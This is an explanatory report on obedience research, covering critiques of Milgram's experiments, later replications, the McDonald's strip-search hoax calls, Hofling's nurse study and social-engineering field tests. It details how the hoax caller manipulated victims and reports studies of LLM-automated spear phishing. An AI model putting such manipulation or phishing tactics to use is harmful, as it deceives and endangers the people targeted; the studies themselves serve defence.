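Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants hurt the learner because they identified with the experimenter and the science he represented, and believed they were helping with something worthwhile. They call this engaged followership, and they reject the idea that the participants were obeying orders. In their account, people who identified more with the learner stopped.

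Their best-known evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's four prods. The first is a request, and the second and third give a sort of justification. Only the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order, and almost every time the experimenter used it, the participant refused to continue. Some replied that they did have a choice. If people had been blindly following orders, the clearest order should have worked best.

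Alexander Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth prod always came after three others had failed, so only the most reluctant participants heard it. To avoid this problem, researchers ran another experiment in which different people received different prods, and the direct order again worked worst. But the task was to attach negative descriptions to groups of people, and Grzyb and Dolinski object that it took place online, harmed nobody and put no one under real pressure.

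They also suggest that the fourth prod failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could withdraw at any time. That would apply to their own experiments in Poland, where they gave participants this promise at least three times. It fits the original less well, because Milgram's 1963 article mentions only a promise that people could keep their money. They argue more persuasively that a polite request from someone in charge can effectively be an order, as when a manager asks whether an employee "could possibly" stay late.

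David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University in Britain, describes recordings of 140 sessions in the university's *‘Please continue’*. The experimenter said "Please continue" nearly three times as often as all his other prods combined, and participants almost always carried on. When he argued with them, they tended to leave. The recordings confirm that harsh orders worked badly, but they contain little evidence of a leader winning people over to a cause, since the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire participants.

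Reicher, Haslam and their colleague Joanne Smith also tested their account against Milgram's variations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, they asked 32 social psychologists and 96 first-year students to judge how far each version would lead people to identify with the experimenter or the learner. The versions that scored higher for identifying with the experimenter had produced more obedience. The students had not yet studied Milgram, so they can't simply have been repeating his results. But all the judges were imagining how other people would feel, which the forecasting experiments suggest is unreliable. Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that, for one of the versions with the most obedience, the experts thought participants would identify more with the learner.

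For *Shock Treatment*, Alexander Haslam and colleagues restaged five versions of Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character without knowing what the experiment was about. Those who identified more with the experimenter gave stronger shocks. The actors had no real victim in the next room and were deciding what an invented person would do, so this is fairly weak evidence that identifying with the experimenter leads people to obey.

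In a more telling test, Grzyb and colleagues told some participants that the memory study was commercial market research. These participants obeyed as much as those who thought it was purely scientific. One could reply that people may also identify with a company's project, but then it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

### Doubts about the shocks

If participants realised that the shocks were fake, they had no ethical limit to break. Milgram's archive casts doubt on his claim that nearly all of them were convinced. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by his assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' belief in the learner's pain with the strength of the shocks they gave. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed gave weaker shocks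 on average than those who had some doubt. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

This probably means Milgram's headline figure overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But participants filled in the questionnaires after the experiment, when someone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say he never really believed the shocks were real. We therefore can't tell from the questionnaires whether people obeyed because they had doubts or reported doubts because they had obeyed.

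Ninety-one conversations recorded immediately after sessions are similarly ambiguous. Most of the obedient participants said they had continued because the learner wasn't really being harmed. Some may have guessed that he was acting. Others may have believed that the shocks were real and painful, but trusted the experimenter's assurance that they did no permanent damage. The deception had worked on those people by hiding the fact that their ethical limit applied.

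Disbelief also explains the variations poorly. The learner's screams were no less convincing when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, yet obedience fell from 25 of 40 participants to 9 of 40. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) conclude in *True believers* that disbelief cannot easily account for how people behaved in the experiments and their many replications, or for what they said about the experience.

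### What the recordings show about obedient participants

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Political Psychology* in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined whether obedient participants followed the experimenter's instructions. They used 136 recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one. For each shock, the participant was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation when a participant skipped a step or did it in a way that defeated its purpose.

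None of the participants who went to 450 volts followed the procedure throughout. They always gave the shock, but on average 48.4% of their shock sequences contained a violation. Among those who quit, the figure was 30.6% for the period before they refused, and several committed no violations. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. He could not have heard it, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected these violations.

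These findings are hard to reconcile with the agentic state. Milgram thought that obedient people took pride in carrying out their duties properly, but the people who obeyed to the end did the job worse than those who quit. The theory could be weakened to say that people hand over responsibility without becoming conscientious about the work. The findings are a bigger problem for engaged followership, because someone who is hurting a man for the sake of a memory experiment should want the memory test to be valid, and reading questions over his screams makes it worthless.

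The recordings are weaker evidence against the other accounts. Violations rose sharply as the learner's protests grew, as one would expect if people were under pressure and trying to finish quickly. Prozi read the words as fast as he could towards the end. A participant who thought the experiment was a sham might also have been careless, though it is less clear why he would become more careless as the screaming got worse. The theory of small steps makes no prediction about how well people follow the procedure.

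Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence trapped participants in a situation where the rules had broken down but the shocks had to continue, and that this was a form of coercive control. "Pressure" seems a better word, since the experimenter never threatened anyone.

Timing may also explain part of the gap between 48.4% and 30.6%. Violations were few early in a session and many in the last part, after the learner had gone silent. People who quit never reached that last part, so their average leaves out the stage when violations were consistently high. Comparing the two groups over the same range of voltages would show how much of the gap remains.

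An audio recording can't show why a participant skipped a step. Participants may have been frightened or forgetful, or they may have talked over the screams to avoid hearing them. The tapes also can't show whether a participant who said nothing believed the shocks were real, or what he thought about hurting people before he arrived.

### Later experiments

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full procedure. In 2006, Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University ran a limited version, which he published in 2009. He screened out vulnerable volunteers and stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released and where Milgram's participants had been most likely to quit. *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, published in Scientific American, describes Burger's obedience rates as "only slightly lower" than Milgram's. So people had not become much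 more defiant in 45 years, although some of those willing to pass 150 volts might well have refused later.

Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski have used this shortened procedure many times in Poland. In their 2025 experiment, 40 participants only tested the learner, as in Milgram's version, and 36 of them pressed all ten switches. Another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching him the material, and 31 pressed all ten. The difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to prod the second group more often, which suggests that getting to know the learner made people more reluctant. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, an earlier Polish experiment, 35 of 40 participants pressed every switch. Half the participants expected to change places with the learner afterwards, but this made no difference to the results.

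Obeying to the end was easier in these studies than in Milgram's, so their higher rates are not directly comparable with his. The Polish sessions ended at the tenth switch, and in 2025 Grzyb and Dolinski also removed the learner's demand to be released, leaving only the cries of pain.

Grzyb and Dolinski have also replaced the experimenter with a humanoid robot. About nine in ten participants pressed all ten switches, whether the instructions came from the robot or from a human professor. People may have treated the robot as an authority, or assumed that it was passing on the wishes of the university that had set up the laboratory.

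Emilie Caspar of Ghent University avoids the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) introduced the method, in which pairs of volunteers take turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks on the experimenter's orders. In Le and Caspar's *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, 70 people in Ghent each received 96 orders, 64 of them to give a shock, while watching the other person's hand twitch on live video. They refused to shock on 22.4% of all trials, or roughly a third of the orders to shock, though some people never refused.

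Participants who identified strongly with the experimenter were no more obedient than the rest, which is further evidence against engaged followership. However, the group with low identification averaged 4.46 on a seven-point scale, so the comparison was between moderate and strong identification.

The experiment also tested something close to the agentic state. After pressing a button, participants heard a beep and estimated how long the delay had been. People tend to judge the delay to be shorter when they feel they caused the outcome, so the estimates indirectly measure how much in control they feel. Le and Caspar found a weaker sense of control when people obeyed an order to shock than when they refused one, which seems to fit Milgram's theory. But people who obeyed an order *not* to shock felt about as much in control as those who disobeyed. The weaker sense of control therefore seems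 linked to hurting someone under orders, not to obedience in general.

In another experiment with real shocks, the experimenter's orders hardly changed how many shocks people ordered. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, 40 people passed the experimenter's orders on to someone else, who gave the shocks. They relayed an average of 24.63 of the 30 orders to shock, and 12 people said they had deliberately disobeyed at times. When the same people were free to decide in 60 trials, they ordered an average of 24.34 shocks. Milgram's participants had behaved quite differently when they could choose, perhaps because a mild shock to a fellow volunteer doesn't cross most people's limits.

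### How participants resisted

Nearly all the participants who obeyed in Milgram's laboratory showed some sign of reluctance. *The six forms of resistance shown by participants* (Jarrett, 2015) summarises work by the sociologist Matthew Hollander, who transcribed 117 of the recordings and found six ways in which people resisted. Three were indirect: hesitating, swearing or exclaiming, and laughing after an order. Both obedient and defiant participants used delaying tactics like these, presumably hoping that the experimenter would call a halt.

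The other three forms of resistance were open: participants questioned the experimenter, spoke to the learner, or said they did not want to go on. Jarrett reports that only those who eventually quit asked the learner whether he was willing to continue, which gave him a say in the decision. Prozi called out to ask if the learner was all right, but then left the decision to the experimenter.

Of the people who quit, 98% had said at least once that they wanted to stop, which is almost true by definition. But 19% of those who went to 450 volts had also told the experimenter that they wanted to stop, and continued anyway. Some of them may just have been upset rather than stating an ethical limit. The 19% also leaves out anyone who thought the shocks were wrong but kept quiet.

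Some participants resisted secretly by touching the switches as briefly as they could. One later told Milgram that giving the shortest shock possible "asserted my humanity". Milgram thought these gestures made it easier to keep obeying, because they let people feel they were on the right side.

Participants had to do very little to refuse outright. Brandt said, "I don't think we should continue," and kept refusing through the experimenter's remaining prods. Others got up from the chair. One man in the first experiment heard the learner banging on the wall and said he was going to "chicken out", as though stopping were the cowardly choice. He apologised, said he couldn't do that to a man, and told the experimenter to take back the cheque, though it was his to keep.

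## Hoax telephone calls to restaurants and hospitals

From 1994 to 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer telephoned restaurants and shops across the United States and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search their own employees. Some of the calls led to sexual assaults. Researchers had tried a milder form of this method in a hospital in the 1960s, when a stranger on the telephone claimed to be a doctor and ordered nurses to give an overdose. These cases show the effect of a false story more clearly than Milgram's experiments do, because the managers and nurses had only a voice on the telephone, while Milgram's participants could see the man giving the instructions and the laboratory around him.

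### A decade of calls

Judge Acree (2009), in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn*, wrote for the Kentucky Court of Appeals that the caller had succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. Detectives believed he had caused at least 70 strip searches in as many as 30 states, according to *The Vault*, from the local broadcaster WHAS11. The victims were usually employees, but ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) describes a Taco Bell manager in Phoenix who picked out a customer and searched her.

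These figures include only the calls that worked. Overlawyered's *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009), a post on a legal blog, describes a caller who rang dozens of restaurants until somebody believed him. If that is right, most managers may have hung up. The method clearly worked on ordinary managers repeatedly, but nobody knows what proportion complied.

### The call to Mount Washington

The best-documented call reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004, a busy Friday. A surveillance camera recorded what happened in the office.

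Donna Summers, an assistant manager, answered the telephone at about 4:56 p.m. The caller said he was a police officer investigating the theft of a purse or wallet, and he described a young woman who worked there. Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18 and had just agreed to stay for a second shift. The caller told Ogborn that either her managers could search her in the office or the police would arrest her and search her at the station. She agreed to the office search. On his instructions, Summers took her phone and car keys and then her clothes, and carried them out of the room. Kim Dockery, another assistant manager, gave Ogborn an apron to cover herself and went back to work.

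Summers was also needed in the restaurant, so the caller told her to find a man to sit with Ogborn. She brought in a cook, Jason Bradley, who refused to take part. The caller then asked whether Summers was married. When she said she was engaged, he told her to send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, a 43-year-old exterminator with no connection to McDonald's. Nix arrived within 15 minutes. Over nearly two hours, he followed the caller's instructions to humiliate, beat and sexually assault Ogborn. After he left, Summers put a maintenance worker, Thomas Simms, on the telephone. Simms also refused, and the hoax ended after more than three hours.

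### How the caller kept the story going

The caller said he was a police officer and that he had the store manager, Lisa Siddons, on another line. One call to Siddons would have exposed the second claim, but that claim also gave Summers a reason not to call, since her boss apparently knew about the matter already. Ogborn then heard the accusation from Summers, whom she trusted. As Acree pointed out, Ogborn faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the false authority of the police.

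The caller needed very few facts. Ogborn told ABC News that when she came into the office, Summers said into the telephone, "Here she is. This is the girl you described." The description, a small young woman in a McDonald's uniform, could have fit almost anyone on the staff. But once Summers had matched it to a particular person, the caller seemed to know who the thief was. Fortune-tellers use much the same trick when they make a vague statement and let the customer supply the rest.

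The choice between the office and the police station made a strip search look like a favour, an example of Bandura's advantageous comparison. It also distracted both women from the obvious alternative of waiting for an officer to arrive.

The search began with Ogborn's pockets, and asking a suspected thief to empty her pockets doesn't seem outrageous. Each further step Summers ordered was only a little worse than the last. The steps also took away Ogborn's means of resisting, since she couldn't call anyone without her phone or easily leave without her clothes. She later said she had wanted to run but would have found it too humiliating to run through the restaurant naked.

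The caller also kept the people involved apart. Ogborn was behind a closed door, and Summers was hurrying between the office and the evening rush. Ogborn says she begged for help every time Summers came in, and that when she asked Summers to call the police, Summers replied that they were still waiting for the officer. Summers denies that Ogborn pleaded with her or asked for the police. According to the appeals court, Ogborn objected throughout, and her managers felt some sympathy but refused to let her go.

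Finally, the caller divided the steps from a report of theft to a sexual assault between two people. Summers carried out the search and left. When her fiancé, Nix, arrived, the suspect was already undressed and Summers was already convinced that the police were in charge. She didn't learn until later what Nix had done. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. The hoax caller partly made up for his absence by always having somebody in the room to act for him.

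### The rule in the manual

McDonald's had a written rule against what Summers did. In a statement reproduced in ABC News' *McDonald's Response* (2005), the company quoted its operations manual, which prohibited staff from searching any employee or customer, or detaining anyone against their will. According to the manual, no genuine police force would ask for such a search, and staff who received such a request were to try to get the caller's name and number and call the local police. McDonald's said it had given managers guidance about hoax calls several times before 2004.

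The appeals court took a harsher view, holding that the evidence supported the conclusion that management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant managers about the calls, and that a proper warning would have stopped the hoax from succeeding again. However, McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police. None of the Mount Washington employees who spoke to ABC News remembered seeing the warning in the manual.

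The rules covered this situation, but the employees didn't know that. This complicates an explanation that the psychologist Jeff Gardere gave the broadcaster. He thought the caller picked fast-food restaurants because their staff follow rules strictly and would be lost in a situation the rules didn't cover.

It is also hard to say what ethical limit Summers held. A rule that an employee doesn't remember reading is the company's limit rather than hers, and nobody had asked Summers beforehand whether she would strip-search a colleague because a stranger told her to. She later said, "I thought I was doing what I was supposed to be doing." If that is true, she saw no conflict between the search and her own standards at the time.

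### The men who refused

The caller told Bradley, who was 27, to have Ogborn drop the apron. Bradley refused and told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable. He walked out and went back to work without calling anyone, and Summers looked for somebody else.

Simms, who was 58, later received the same request. He told Summers that the man wanted Ogborn to drop her apron so that Simms could see her without it. "Do what?" Summers replied. She rang Siddons, who said she had been asleep. By then, Simms and several other employees had also decided that the call was a fraud.

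Both men noticed what the caller was asking for, and WHAS11 reports that both suspected a hoax. They could judge the request without proving that the caller was lying, because it would have been just as wrong coming from a real police officer.

Arriving late, without having been drawn in by the earlier steps, does not by itself explain their refusals, because Nix also arrived late and obeyed the instruction that Bradley had just refused. Nix had come because his fiancée asked him to, which may have made him more trusting, but three people are too few to show why he obeyed and the others refused.

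The worst of the abuse came after Bradley refused to take part and left. Simms's refusal ended it, probably because he told Summers exactly what the caller wanted, and this finally led her to check part of the story.

### What the courts decided

McDonald's fired Summers, and prosecutors charged her with unlawful imprisonment. She entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that the evidence is enough to convict but does not admit guilt, and received probation for a misdemeanour. ABC News reports that Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse, sexual misconduct and unlawful imprisonment, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

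In October 2006 a jury acquitted the accused caller, a Florida prison guard, of all charges. Detectives had video of a man buying the phone card used for the call. The defence disputed that the defendant was the man in the video and argued that buying the card didn't prove who had used it. Prosecutors had no recording of the caller's voice and no witness who had seen the defendant make the call. The only people convicted over the events in Mount Washington were two of those the caller had deceived.

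Ogborn sued McDonald's for failing to protect her. The company maintained that she was responsible for her own injuries because she hadn't realised the call was a hoax, according to Fox News' *McDonald's faces major lawsuit from strip search hoax*. Summers also sued McDonald's for causing her distress by not warning her.

In 2007 a jury found for both women. It awarded Ogborn about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, and Summers $100,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2009 but cut Summers's punitive award to $400,000. McDonald's then settled, according to *McDonald’s Settles Case Involving Punitive Damages for Strip Search* (2010), a note by the law firm Horvitz Levy. The outcome was unusual, since courts had generally thrown out other lawsuits blaming restaurants for the hoax, according to Overlawyered.

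### Whether deception excuses the act

Both criminal cases ended in pleas, so they don't settle whether the lie excused Summers or Nix. The civil jury came closer to settling it when it found that neither Summers nor Dockery had been negligent, even though Summers had already been convicted for her part in the events.

The two results are compatible. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the jurors had heard that McDonald's knew about the hoaxes and hadn't told its managers. They could think that Summers had been as careful as could be expected with her training. But she had meant to detain Ogborn and take her clothes, whatever she believed about the caller. Acree explained that a finding that someone wasn't negligent doesn't protect them or their employer from a claim over an intentional wrong. The opinion treats Summers as an "unwitting accomplice" but attributes part of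 her distress to "lapses in her own judgment, however psychologically justified."

The expert witnesses all agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey anyone they see as an authority. That may well explain what Summers did, but it is weaker as an excuse, because Bradley and Simms presumably had the same instinct.

The court expected much less of Ogborn, who had heard the same lie. McDonald's argued that she had agreed to the search to clear her name and keep her job. The judges replied that she had objected repeatedly, that the managers had taken her clothes and threatened her with the police, and that someone had always stood between her and a door she thought was locked. They cited an older Kentucky case in which a railway inspector claimed to be a detective and ordered a man into a car. The man did not have to ask whether a detective had the right to do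 that. It seems fair to demand more checking from the person who detains someone than from the person detained, since the detained person suffers if the story is false.

The lie excuses Summers's early actions more than her later ones. If the caller really had been a police officer, keeping Ogborn in the office and asking her to empty her pockets would have looked like ordinary cooperation with the police. A strip search by a restaurant manager would still have been improper, but Summers might not have known that. Leaving an undressed teenager alone with a man from outside the company, however, would have been wrong whoever had ordered it. Summers also had more than three hours to make the telephone call that eventually exposed the hoax.

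Nix has a much weaker excuse, since no police officer can authorise a sexual assault. The caller's lie hid who was giving the instructions but not what Nix was doing. Nix testified he thought he was following an officer's orders and felt that the caller "had control of his mind". Yet he threw Ogborn the apron and told her to keep quiet whenever Summers came in, which suggests he knew what Summers would think. After leaving the restaurant, he phoned a friend and said he had done something terribly bad.

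The caller had pressured Nix for two hours, so he may not have weighed each instruction calmly, and that pressure may reduce his blame. But no threat made it impossible for him to refuse, and Bradley had refused the first instruction and gone back to the kitchen.

### An unknown doctor on the telephone

Unlike a restaurant manager, who has no experience of helping the police with searches, nurses are used to carrying out doctors' orders and are trained to recognise a bad one. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment testing whether nurses would carry out a bad one. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him or knew about the study.

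The caller asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He then told her to give a patient 20 milligrams, saying he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Astroten was an invented name for a harmless pill, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

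The order broke the rules. The hospital did not allow nurses to give medication on telephone instructions, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the dose was twice the limit on the box. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. These included 10 of the 12 qualified nurses, so the large number of students, who might have been more idealistic or less familiar with how wards worked, can't account for the gap.

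In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high, although the limit was printed on the box Dr Smith had sent them to. His false identity and his hurry made the order seem routine, and they didn't check. The others had seen the limit but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. That assumption can be reasonable, because a doctor may know something about a patient that justifies a higher dose, but these nurses didn't know that the caller was a doctor.

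The order would have broken the rules even if a real Dr Smith had given it. But the nurses said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused, so the pretext fitted a habit the hospital already tolerated. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a commonly ignored rule than of whether nurses would knowingly poison a patient.

The callers still needed a false identity. No nurse would give an unfamiliar drug on the orders of a caller with no connection to medicine, just as no manager would search an employee for a caller who admitted to being a member of the public. A polite request alone is therefore unlikely to have got the same result. But the nurses may have relied on the caller's supposed expertise or followed the ward's usual practice, rather than submitting to authority as such.

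### A drug the nurses knew

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson published a version of the experiment that was closer to normal hospital work. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to their colleagues. Only two nurses prepared to give the drug.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
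|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real doctor's name, known to the nurses |
| Drug | Invented | Familiar |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult them |
| Set out to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. The use of a real doctor's name is the least likely reason that far fewer nurses complied, because a name they recognised should have made the pretext more convincing. It seems more plausible that they refused because they knew what too much Valium does, or because a colleague could confirm their doubts, though a familiar doctor might be easier to challenge than a stranger. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years since the earlier experiment.

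Having colleagues nearby doesn't always help. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, in which 48 hospital teams treated a simulated emergency involving a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug for the patient's heart rhythm, and 24 of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the senior doctor behaved more hierarchically. Bradley also had colleagues a few steps away, but he didn't ask any of them to help him stop what was happening.

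A pretext can almost completely hide a wrong from someone who can't judge the act for herself, such as a nurse asked to give a drug she has never heard of. It deceives people much less when they can see the harm. Most of the nurses who knew Valium refused, and so did Bradley and Simms. Nix carried on even though he could see the harm, and the pretext gave him little more than a police officer to blame.

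## Field tests on employees: keys, fraudulent emails and training

Security researchers have tested employees with harmless copies of real attacks, such as asking for an office key or sending a fraudulent email. The share of people who complied ranged from under 2% to more than 60%, depending largely on the request and how ordinary it seemed. Unlike the records of the hoax calls, the results include people who refused. Several tests also measured whether warning employees beforehand helped, and usually it helped only a little or only for a short time.

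### Security rules as ethical limits

An employee who accepts an organisation's security policy agrees not to give outsiders keys, passwords or other people's data. That counts as a stated ethical limit, because breaking the agreement can hurt others. For example, a stranger with a hospital password may be able to read patients' records. But the limit is weaker than a personal conviction, because people accept the policy as a job requirement, often without reading it closely, and may regard parts of it as a nuisance.

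Many victims also think they are keeping the rule. If a caller says that an employee's computer is infected and offers a program to clean it, the employee who installs the program believes he is protecting the network. This is still an override, but the caller changed the employee's beliefs about the computer rather than his view of right and wrong. Field tests are therefore better evidence of how often deception works than of how often people act against their convictions.

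### A stranger asks for the key

In 2015 Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands published an experiment in which 31 people playing attackers visited 118 university employees in their offices. *Physical location of smart key activators*, a later paper on the key test, explains that each visitor followed a script in which they described a problem, offered a solution and asked the employee to hand over their office key.

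The researchers had warned some employees, chosen at random, about this kind of fraud. Of the employees they had warned, 37.0% handed over the key, compared with 62.5% of the others. Half of the visitors also used authority to back up the request, but this made no detectable difference.

Bullée's doctoral thesis, which covered 162 people, gives a slightly lower compliance rate of 58.6% for the unwarned employees, according to the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017). The percentages imply that he kept the same 46 warned employees and added 44 unwarned ones. The 2015 figures probably measure the warning's effect better, because they compare the groups the researchers originally formed at random.

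Some employees gave away more than the visitor had asked for. In the university's article *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), Bullée said that people often handed over a whole bunch of keys, including those to their home and car. They probably didn't suspect a thief. They seem to have thought they were helping someone fix a problem, and so didn't think of the rule about strangers.

In *Psychological manipulation*, an article for the British security research centre CREST, Bullée reports that only 3% of the academic researchers who answered a survey said they would give a stranger their office key. But as in the letter experiments, the wording of the question may have prompted people to say no. It mentions a stranger and a key, while the visitor at the door had a problem and gave a reason for asking.

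### Cialdini's principles

Many social engineers and the researchers who study them use six principles of influence listed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. We tend to defer to those with authority, agree with those we like, and copy what others are doing, which Cialdini calls social proof. We also feel an urge to return favours (reciprocity) and want to act in line with what we have already said or done (consistency). The sixth principle is scarcity, which makes an offer more attractive when time or places are running out.

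In *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues divided 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers into single exchanges between attacker and target, and noted which persuasion principles the attacker used. Authority appeared considerably more often than any other principle, and most of the exchanges that used a principle used only one. *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks* (2020) examined 86 real telephone attacks found in articles and videos. Authority was again among the most common principles, along with social proof and distraction, which is not one of Cialdini's six principles.

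The frequent use of authority in the attacks the books describe doesn't show that it makes attacks succeed. If social engineers claim authority in most of their attempts, it will appear in most of their successes even if it adds nothing. The books also come from people describing their own exploits, who have little reason to include failed calls. The experiment with keys was a better test, because the visitors made the same request with and without authority.

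That experiment found no effect of authority, which is surprising given Milgram's results. Perhaps the visitors were not very convincing as authorities, or their story was good enough without authority. With 118 employees, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect. Authority may matter most when a request would otherwise make no sense, as in the hoax calls, whereas almost anyone might need to borrow a key for a few minutes.

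### Fraudulent emails written by AI

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get people to reveal information or open a harmful link, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Even slight tailoring helps the attacker. In another of Bullée's tests, 593 university employees received an email asking for personal details. Of those who received a generic version, 19.3% complied, compared with 28.9% of those whose email addressed them by name.

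Personalizing a fraudulent email beyond the target's name used to require someone to research each target, so criminals had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring each email. LLMs can now do both the research and the writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with 101 volunteers. The system searched the web for information about each person and used it to write an email, at a cost of about four cents.

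The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

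With about 25 people in each group, these percentages are rough. The comparison with human experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group and the AI wrote a different one for each person. The volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, had told the researchers what they worked on and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect something relevant. They had not promised to avoid links. The study shows that AI could write a convincing email in 2024, but it gives little evidence about employees breaking a rule.

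Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in a much larger trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its regular security training. A week before the first emails, all staff were told in a briefing to delete anything suspicious and not to click on its links.

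| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides by the number sent, including some that never arrived. It concludes that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

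That probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The AI could personalise an email only if it found something about the recipient online, so most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Roughly 7% of them clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the one written by a person. Compared with those rates, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2.

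Personalised emails also worked worst on the people with the longest profiles. Only 6.3% of them clicked, hardly more than clicked on a generic email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and strayed from the details, which made the emails vaguer.

A better model might not have that problem. The researchers were imitating a criminal who wants to avoid detection, so they used small models that ran on a single graphics card and were far weaker than the best available in 2026. Their human writer, a senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each target, did more than twice as well with the same information. But the AI emails cost about three cents each, and an attacker who needs only one employee to click may prefer thousands of mediocre emails to a hundred good ones.

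The trial recorded clicks but did not measure whether anyone would have gone on to enter a password. In a follow-up survey, recipients of the personalised AI emails said they had felt little pressure to click, although only 19 people across all the groups completed the survey.

### A warning that lasted about a week

The warning in the key experiment cut compliance by about two-fifths, which suggests that telling people about a fraud can protect them. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested how long the protection lasts. They telephoned 48 researchers in one university building, claimed that the researchers' computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program from an untrusted website. Some departments had received a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder with a reminder to verify requests.

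Without a warning, 12 of 26 people ran the program. One week after the warning, only 1 of 11 did. After two weeks, 6 of 11 did, which was no better than with no warning.

The difference between the results after one week and after two rests on five people, so the exact timing means little. The researchers also moved anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet into the unwarned group. This probably makes the warning look more effective than it was, because it leaves out people who had ignored it. But it also makes the two-week result more striking, since all 11 people in that group remembered the leaflet and more than half still ran the program. They may not have connected the warning with the helpful person on the telephone.

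### The hospital trial

Large employers usually repeat their training, which might keep its effects from fading. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Anyone who clicked saw either a training page or, in a randomly chosen control group, an ordinary error message. There were four kinds of training, some with interactive questions and some using the email that had just fooled the employee.

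On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The subject of the email affected click rates far more, as selected results show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
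| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
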